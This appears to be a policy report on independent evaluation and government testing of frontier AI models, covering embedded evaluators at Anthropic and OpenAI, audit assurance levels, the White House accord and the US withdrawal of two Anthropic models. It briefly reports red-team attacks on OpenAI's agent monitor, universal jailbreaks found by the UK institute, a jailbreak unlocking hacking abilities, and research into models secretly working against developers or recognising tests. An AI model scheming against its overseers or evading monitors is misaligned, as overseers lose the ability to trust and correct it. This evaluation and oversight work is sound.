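Some supporters of the FRONTIER Act say it could be better. Fathom welcomed it as the most complete federal framework so far for outside verification (Fathom (2026)). Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of AI companies, praised its "strong auditing provisions" but wanted further changes, according to Capitol Releases. Subramanyam called the bill "not perfect" and said that Congress needed a bill that could pass. That is a fair argument for starting with licensed verifiers, since a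 weak outside check is probably better than none and Congress can strengthen it later.

It is less persuasive as a reason to let developers choose their verifiers, because once IVOs had clients and developers had verifiers they liked, both would have a reason to oppose a switch to assigned verifiers. The bill does order Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, to report every year on whether IVOs are independent of the AI industry and to recommend changes. The first report would be due a year after the bill became law, before any developer had to retain an IVO.

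## Evaluators and auditors that AI developers engage voluntarily

While the FRONTIER Act is in committee, some developers have given outside evaluators access under private agreements. Anthropic gives staff from one nonprofit much the same access as its own risk researchers have, and OpenAI has given four organisations more limited access. These evaluators report what they find but cannot stop a release. Six companies have also promised the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, but the promise does not define who counts as an auditor.

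### METR at Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models and reviews developers' claims about their risks. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers shared their most capable internal models and then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) went further and announced "employee-like access" for a METR team.

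Six METR staff have company equipment and workspace at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use roughly the same internal tools as the company's risk-assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR will publish its findings. Anthropic has given up any right to block publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may describe these redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified.

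Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Both get less access and more limited publication rights than METR.

Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The working arrangements are similar, but a bank examiner represents a government that can punish the bank, and the bank cannot remove the examiner. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

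METR does not depend on fees from Anthropic. It took no payment for its first long assessment there, though it used free tokens (credit for running the models), mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. With that money it could keep operating if it lost a developer's goodwill, but it would still lose the access it needs for its reports.

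### What METR found, and what readers could see of it

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for eleven weeks, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, but would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

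The access revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. In August the company said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

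Anthropic had set a threshold meant to give early warning of danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Nobody could have made that criticism so precisely from the public report alone.

Readers had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The assessment began two months before the October announcement, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information from it, a much wider right than the one it later described. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out details that could help other developers move faster, which is believable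 because the evidence concerned how to improve models quickly. METR was able to list the important evidence it had to leave out, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

METR has also found faults in safeguards already in use. One of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR reported several new weaknesses in October 2026. The testers also learned that, when they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. OpenAI has since started to monitor them. As with the purchase records at PIP, it was useful to ask whether a check that the company relied on covered everything it was supposed to.

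### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators employee-level access. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four assessors in a pilot. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Transluce also writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

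OpenAI gives each assessor a separate subject and decides what it needs to see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out most of the terms:

| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
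| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, samples of its work and monitoring records |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own software |

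Examining the development process is an improvement on testing finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test shortly before release could not have caught the recent incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier. A developer may also use a dangerous model internally for months before anyone outside sees it.

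OpenAI limits publication more tightly than Anthropic does. It may ask evaluators to delay publication and redact confidential information. In Transluce's agreement, this covers intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could include almost everything an evaluator learns only through inside access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, but it can have the evidence for that finding redacted if the evidence is confidential.

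Apollo also needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing anything employees have told it, unless it can establish the fact another way. Suppose an engineer says that a team switched off a monitor for a week. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If they don't, and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but at Boeing, employees were the first to see the danger in MCAS, and some of their concerns never reached the FAA.

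Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models, even if one turns out to be far more deceptive than the models OpenAI sells. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, to which Transluce can also take disputes over access. Someone other than OpenAI's managers will therefore see the full findings, but nobody is required to send them to an outside authority.

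Transluce's pilot starts in early December and lasts six weeks, with a more complete assessment planned for 2027. Apollo has six people for four months, or two person-years if they all work full time. Both periods are short for learning a frontier developer's systems. OpenAI can also reject individual Transluce staff over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest.

### Money and personal ties

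Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI pays for computing and supplies equipment and workspace, much as Anthropic did for METR. These contributions are less worrying than a fee because the evaluator keeps none of the money, but they let the developer decide how much testing the evaluator can do.

Apollo does research, offers a monitoring product called Watcher, and has worked with OpenAI to test methods for stopping models from scheming. That experience helps it know where to look for problems, but could also make it less willing to conclude that methods it helped test are inadequate.

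Goodfire is harder to count as an independent assessor. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, though it will publish some results. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The work may well make models safer, but under the ISO/IEC definitions, a consultant who works for the maker and under its control counts as part of the maker.

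Personal relationships can matter even when no money is involved. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that financial auditors with similar ties might have to withdraw. The frontier AI profession is so small that banning all such ties would exclude many of the people who can do the work, but evaluators could still keep anyone with a close friend or partner at a company off the team that judges it. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic over the warning threshold is some evidence that these ties have not stopped it from speaking out, though the disagreement did not threaten a product launch.

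Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and to be financially and operationally independent of it. Brundage and colleagues would go further:

- Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships.
- Standard terms of engagement would stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor.
- People moving between developers and auditors, in either direction, would have to wait for a cooling-off period.
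- The industry would urgently look for ways to pay auditors that do not depend on the company they audit.

OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Standard terms are missing, as the differences between METR's and Transluce's rights show.

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, is meant to set minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. If other evaluators do the same, readers could compare the evaluators' access and independence without reading each contract. But documenting conditions against a standard does not make an evaluation independent, because a report can accurately describe poor conditions.

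### The four assurance levels

Two evaluators can both report "no serious problem" after very different amounts of checking. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much confidence such a report deserves. A first-level audit can mainly judge a particular system. At the second level, auditors see more non-public information and examine the whole organisation, and at the third and fourth they rely progressively less on the company's word.

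For example, a developer might say that it monitors every AI agent working inside the company, even though one research team runs thousands of agents with no monitor.

| Level | What the auditor might find | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The monitor misses some kinds of misbehaviour | The unmonitored team, if nobody mentions it |
| 2 | The team, by comparing monitoring logs with the company's computing records | A team that the company left out of both |
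| 3 | The missing records, by checking them against the chips and electricity in use | A careful deception that also falsified those measurements |
| 4 | Even a deliberate and well-organised deception | Minor deceptions, and dangers that nobody knows how to test for |

In January 2026 the first level was the highest anyone had reached, and Brundage and colleagues recommended the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. METR's discovery about the reinforcement learning runs and its comparison of Anthropic's public and private reports look like second-level findings, but each covered a single topic, and the second level requires a broader view of the company.

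The levels rate the depth of an audit, so a developer could pass a fourth-level audit and still be taking unacceptable risks. The ratings would also need expiry conditions. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true, for example after the developer changes the model. Lloyd's Register used a simpler method, printing the date of the last survey under each ship's grade.

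### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. It had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published the deadlines that Stan lists:

| What each company must do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
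| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check compliance | January 2027 |

The companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have the standards, which is an odd order. An auditor could use that month to plan and arrange access. But each company will set its own standards, so one with easy standards could get a good report more easily than a stricter rival.

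According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its four pilots as part of keeping its promises under the accord. Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access. Both companies may therefore argue that they have already met the deadline. It is doubtful whether these evaluators count as auditors in the usual sense. For instance, METR is looking for misbehaviour in one training run at OpenAI. This work is valuable, but it does not show whether the company follows its own safety controls.

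Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who may conduct the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. A firm could audit controls that it had helped a developer design, or agree to a scope that left out the greatest dangers.

Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business if the government required accreditation. The criticism is still sound, and the omission leaves the companies free to choose whichever auditors suit them. Desai proposes minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their commercial ties and independent review of their work. Desai also points to a joint offering from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, an AI underwriting company, which combines an established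 examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. This kind of assurance suits a business buying an AI agent better than a government worried about a catastrophe.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and that developers do not make the kind of standard claims an auditor could confirm or refute. Accreditation cannot solve this more basic problem, because even a well-qualified and honest auditor would lack an agreed test. Cotra wants companies to make more of the evidence public so that researchers can work out what the standards should be. Anthropic's redactions in November show how hard that may be when the same evidence could help competitors.

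The industry could set common rules itself. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that oversees the accord and may let developers set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety standards. Brundage and colleagues prefer a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. Their plan better protects against developers writing easy rules for themselves, but creating the nonprofit would require a law or a willing government.

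### How far they resemble the early ship registers

Lloyd's Register also began without building rules, so the lack of a settled method is no reason to dismiss METR or Apollo. Their work may eventually produce standards, as Lloyd's Register's experience with experimental iron ships did. That will take longer if each evaluator's best evidence stays inside the company where it was found.

The bigger difference is that the underwriters who paid for the first Register Book stood to lose money on a bad ship, while METR's funders do not lose money if it misjudges a model. Customers can also buy a frontier model without asking whether anyone has assessed it. The White House has asked for auditors but has not said it will refuse to buy from a developer that gets a bad report. Brundage and colleagues suggest making audits a condition of government contracts and clarifying which AI risks insurers cover,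 which could create customers with a reason to demand strict evaluations.

An evaluator also has no certification to withdraw, whereas Lloyd's Register could suspend a ship's class. METR can publish a critical report, subject to redaction, and Transluce can complain to a committee of OpenAI's foundation. The developer can keep selling the model in the meantime and decides whether to invite the evaluator back.

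## Government testing of frontier models

Most government testers, like METR at Anthropic, can work only as long as the developer allows it. The American and British institutes test frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. The European Union and China have laws that let officials require testing. The United States has no such law, but in June 2026 the government used its export powers to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

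### The American and British institutes

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration has renamed it twice, most recently as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

CAISI signed its first testing agreements in 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. By May 2026 it had renegotiated both and added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI has strong technical staff, but no developer or federal agency is legally required to listen to it, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out.

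Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, and a loan from a federal technology fund brings its 2026 budget to about $15 million. The government directorate that approves mining equipment has $36 million, though it has other duties. Until June 2026, CAISI published some of its results. In a 2025 evaluation, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

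The UK AI Security Institute, also founded in 2023, has no regulatory powers either, but it has roughly $80–90 million a year and more than three times CAISI's staff. In December 2025 it reported that its testers had found a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many kinds of forbidden request, in every system they had examined. Finding one was getting harder, however, and the time needed rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

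Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported some privately, but the difference is what one would expect from their budgets.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but they do not need the Commission's approval before release.

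Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, test the model or appoint independent experts to test it. It can ask for access through the developer's ordinary interface or for deeper access, including to source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

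The AI Office has these powers, which CAISI and the British institute lack, but it has fewer people to use them. It had about 125 staff in 2025, many of whom worked on research funding and industrial policy. It offered outside contractors about €9 million to help build tests for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Its best-known publications are guidelines and a code of practice. Under the code, a developer should normally also bring in independent outside evaluators, but the developer selects them.

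### China's registration system

Since August 2023, China has required companies to register generative AI services that could influence public opinion before offering them to the Chinese public. Companies register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The rule covers most chatbots, but not models that a company uses only internally or sells only abroad.

The company starts by testing its own service, or hires someone to do it, against a published national standard. The standard has numerical pass marks:

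| Test | Minimum result |
|---|---|
| 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data | 96% acceptable |
| 1,000 questions from the company's own bank of at least 2,000 | 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | Refuses no more than 5% |

Provincial officials then test the service through accounts the company supplies and pass the application to the national regulator. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 services.

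The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first is political and includes incitement to subvert state power. The others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The 2024 version also told companies to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but set no pass mark for any of these.

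China's system shows that a state can run compulsory tests on hundreds of services when the standard is public and the tests are simple. It is much weaker evidence that a state could do the same for catastrophic risks, which need harder tests and scarcer experts. The fourth test in the table is useful because, without it, a model could pass the third by refusing nearly everything.

### The June order and its classified threshold

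In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with a remarkable ability to find and exploit flaws in software. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave officials 60 days to design a way of examining such models. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out how it should work:

1. Officials develop classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
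2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The two sides choose those partners together.

All of this is voluntary. The order states that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence or approval before release.

Publishing the tests could reveal which attacks the government can carry out or fears most, and the questions can end up in a model's training data, which makes later scores meaningless. But if the tests are classified, a developer cannot see the threshold and design a model to meet it, the way a radio manufacturer can with a UL standard, and has to ask the government whether the model passes.

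The threshold is also based only on cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide someone through making a pathogen would not be covered. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that any trigger, secret or public, should serve only as a first screen, followed by tests for other dangerous capabilities and checks for later changes to the model.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found further gaps. Developers could decline to take part, 30 days might be too short to find the risks, and the order provided no new funding.

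### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed an export licence before any foreigner, in any country, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the company's two most capable models. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

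The concern was that people could get round Fable's safeguards. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, says a US company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way to reach the model's full hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws in software and writing working code to exploit them. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports a fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse such models.

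Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes that the jailbreak was serious. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and a demonstration had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. The company had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but outsiders could check its claim about other models, and withdrawing one model does little for security if a spy can get the same help from another.

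Outsiders cannot tell how much CAISI's testing influenced the decision, because the government has not published an assessment. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export bureau, told a House committee that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). Transformer concluded that CAISI seemed to have tested the model days before the withdrawal, but that its work had little effect on the outcome.

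### How the models came back

On 26 June the department let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5. Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, citing his export bureau's new evaluation of the risks, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, deal with them, and cooperate with the government (DW).

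Anthropic had also retrained its classifier, a separate program that screens for forbidden requests. CAISI confirmed that the new version blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, according to Techopedia. This is the closest an American state laboratory has come to a binding evaluation of a frontier model, though no law set the pass mark.

A 99% success rate is less reassuring than it sounds if an attacker can keep trying. With a 1% chance of success each time, and assuming that the attempts are independent, somebody who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once:

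1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Anthropic also monitors accounts and tries to shut down attackers, so the true figure should be lower. But the test covered just one technique. Testing all the safeguards together against a person free to change tactics would have been more useful.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while the Anthropic models were unavailable. The government intervened because the new model had "Mythos-like" capability, a source told Axios (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026), and Lutnick wanted every relevant part of government to have tested and approved it. Officials hoped that limiting access would keep the model's hacking abilities from criminals and hostile states (Fortune, 2026).

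OpenAI's own tests had suggested a more limited danger. The largest version, Sol, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks for an attack, but it did not assemble a complete attack on its own. OpenAI placed it below its "critical" level for cyber risk. The company nevertheless agreed to limit the initial release on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it shared with the government. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this the normal procedure, saying that it kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems as well as from other users.

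CAISI tested the model further, and the administration cleared it in early July (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview. That is a short delay for a regulated product. A new drug with priority review waits about six months. The delay caused much less disruption than Anthropic's customers faced when they lost models they were already using, which is a good argument for testing before release.

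### The August framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that it was still unavailable on 10 September. In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about it.

Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. The reason is partly practical, since a scheme that relies on developers' cooperation can do little about a Chinese laboratory unwilling to cooperate. But the exclusion leaves a large gap. According to Techopedia, researchers had reproduced the behaviour that led to Fable's withdrawal in Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

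### Licensing without published rules

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is not voluntary in practice. Nobody ordered OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, but the company had just seen the government act against Anthropic's Mythos. The think tank is hostile to the administration, but it accepts that the government may have had good grounds for that action.

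Kessler came close to conceding that testing is not really voluntary. He told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. Companies that decline to volunteer face export controls.

In some ways this is worse for a developer than an ordinary licence. A drug company knows what evidence the FDA wants and when to expect an answer, but in June Anthropic had no published standard to meet, no deadline for a decision and no established way to appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". Kessler also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licence applications, do not have to sign off on a private letter of this kind.

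The directive's legal basis is also doubtful. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada has sued to have the directive set aside.

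Just Security, a law journal, argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system not authorized by statute. That may be right about a general rule, but it is less help to a single company that gets a letter on a Friday evening and has to decide whether to obey, because a lawsuit takes longer than the 18 days the controls lasted.

Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block a model, but it asked for the process to be set out in law and to be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would partly meet this request, since the developer could demand a hearing.

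### The case for state testing

A government can test models using secrets that it would not share with a private evaluator. To judge whether a model gives real help with a nuclear or biological weapon, a tester has to know which steps are difficult, and much of that knowledge is classified. The same is true of cyberattacks, where an NSA analyst can compare a model's work with methods that no company has seen. Private evaluators could get security clearances, but the government would still decide what to show them.

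A state laboratory, like the FDA, also has no client to lose. CAISI has only part of this advantage. Although its budget does not depend on OpenAI, the agreements that give it access to the company's models are voluntary. The European Commission is in a stronger position because a developer that refuses it access risks a fine.

A government can also give its findings legal force. METR could have reported that Fable's safeguards were too weak, and Anthropic could still have gone on selling the model. The Commerce Department's letter took effect the same day. If a model were about to help someone attack a power grid, that speed would matter a great deal, and few people would want a private company to have the power to issue such an order.

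Mistakes do more harm when the evaluator can enforce its verdicts. A wrong verdict from the state can take a useful product away from hundreds of millions of people or clear a dangerous one, whereas an adviser's mistake causes the developer some embarrassment. Models often recognise when they are being tested, which makes verdicts from any evaluator, public or private, less reliable.

### The case against it

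#### Too few people

CAISI's budget would not pay for many engineers who could earn far more at the companies they test. Private evaluators compete for the same people, and one of them, METR, raised $71 million in commitments in six months, nearly five times CAISI's budget for the year.

Congress has been slow to help CAISI. In June the House Science Committee approved a bill to establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would raise the center's budget only to $20 million, because a procedural rule stopped members from going higher. A separate draft bill would have allowed $100 million. CAISI has yet to hire enough experts, and the FAA and the Coast Guard both found it hard to overrule private certifiers after losing their own experts.

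#### Political direction

In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked. Burns' successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months (The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In October Reuters cited a report that three more senior officials would leave for the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). By November, according to two former officials in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

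Supporters of the last change think it could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money, and a testing body is of little use if those in power ignore it. The danger is that officials will soften a finding to suit the president or a favoured company. No public evidence shows that this has happened at CAISI.

The Anthropic case shows why the suspicion is hard to dispel. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with the company since February. Amazon raised its concerns about Anthropic's models with the Treasury secretary, who has no direct responsibility for testing AI (Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026)). Amazon also sells AI models. The decision may have been a sincere response to a real risk, but people already in a dispute with Anthropic, or competing with it, had a way to influence the decision.

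Britain's institute is also close to the prime minister, whom its chief technology officer was advising on AI in July 2026. This closeness seems to have helped the institute more than harmed it, but the institute has not yet had to tell a prime minister something very unwelcome about a company the government wanted to attract.

#### Secrecy

In June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the executive order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. In November CAISI was still not publishing its research. Some findings have to stay secret, since others could use a working jailbreak if it were published. But CAISI could publish which models it tested, for how long, with what access and whether the developer fixed the problems. METR at least told readers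 what kinds of evidence Anthropic had removed from its report.

A laboratory's mistakes are also harder to catch when it doesn't publish its decisions. Because the FDA publishes its decisions, outsiders could see that approvals bunched up before its deadlines, but they can't check CAISI's decisions in the same way.

#### A single point of failure

If one laboratory approves every model, the kinds of flaws it tends to miss can get through in all of them. If a tester misses a serious flaw 30% of the time, adding an equally good tester who works independently would cut the chance of missing it to 9%. The gain is smaller if both use the same tests, which is a reason to let them develop their own. The British institute's findings on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable suggest that a second laboratory does find flaws.

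A central laboratory is also an attractive target for hackers. The Congressional Research Service warns that they might go after the sensitive details about models that would accumulate in federal systems. Breaching one government database could expose the weaknesses of several companies' models.

### An early attempt to divide the work

In 2024, when the American and British institutes were less than a year old, Stein and colleagues studied nine other auditing systems and proposed a three-step method for deciding which tests a government should run itself. The first step is to judge how critical a test is, by criteria such as the possible harm to outsiders and the uncertainty of the risk. Critical tests should go to a public body or an auditor it appoints. The second step is to identify who has the staff, skills and access to do the work, or could acquire them. The third is to match the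 auditor to the test.

These steps led them to divide the testing of frontier models between the state, which takes part in the most sensitive tests, and supervised private firms, which do much of the rest.

They scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on these criteria and a few others, such as how few companies dominate the market. Some of the measurements are rough. They judged the uncertainty of a risk partly by the number of pages in the relevant international standards, and public concern by the number of news stories. They also counted the public staff who work on audits and scaled the number to the American AI industry, which they put at $25 billion a year:

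| Audited activity | Average score | Public audit staff | Scaled to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aircraft | 2.43 | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 2.29 | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.86 | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | Under 30 | Under 30 |

Advanced AI scored somewhere between 1.7 and 2.86, a range that extends from below the score for power grids to above the score for nuclear plants. The scores alone therefore do not determine how much the state should do. The recommendation depends on a judgement that the risks are near the top of the range.

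Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction would need hundreds of public auditors, but the scaling behind this estimate is fragile. The nuclear figure is so large because 40 people oversee a small industry, worth less than $1 billion on the study's own arithmetic. Revenue is also a poor guide to workload, as they acknowledge, since a developer that doubles its sales does not need twice as many tests.

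They also estimate that gathering the evidence on a single threat may take up to a dozen people, which supports the same conclusion more directly. At that rate, five threats would take up to 60 people for one model, and four developers releasing models at about the same time would need up to 240. The real number could be lower now that evaluators can automate more of the work.

The study did not measure whether the audits work, and aviation shows why that matters. Aviation is one of the study's examples of heavy public involvement, yet the FAA delegated most of the certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. A government can be formally responsible for every step and still depend on what the manufacturer chooses to tell it.

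### What has happened since 2024

Governments have followed the advice unevenly. The EU has given its regulator the guaranteed access that Stein and colleagues recommended, and Britain has funded a substantial laboratory, but neither has done both. The United States, where most leading developers are based, has a small laboratory with no guaranteed access and an export bureau that can shut a model down.

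Private firms have taken on some of the work that the study suggested sharing. In October 2026, the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark it developed in partnership with CAISI to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)).

The study would have put public bodies or their appointees in charge of tests that examine a model's internals, but the most sensitive access has gone to private organizations. At OpenAI's invitation, Goodfire examines the internals of its models and METR studies its largest training run. Nothing published shows that CAISI has comparable access to the models' internals or the training run.
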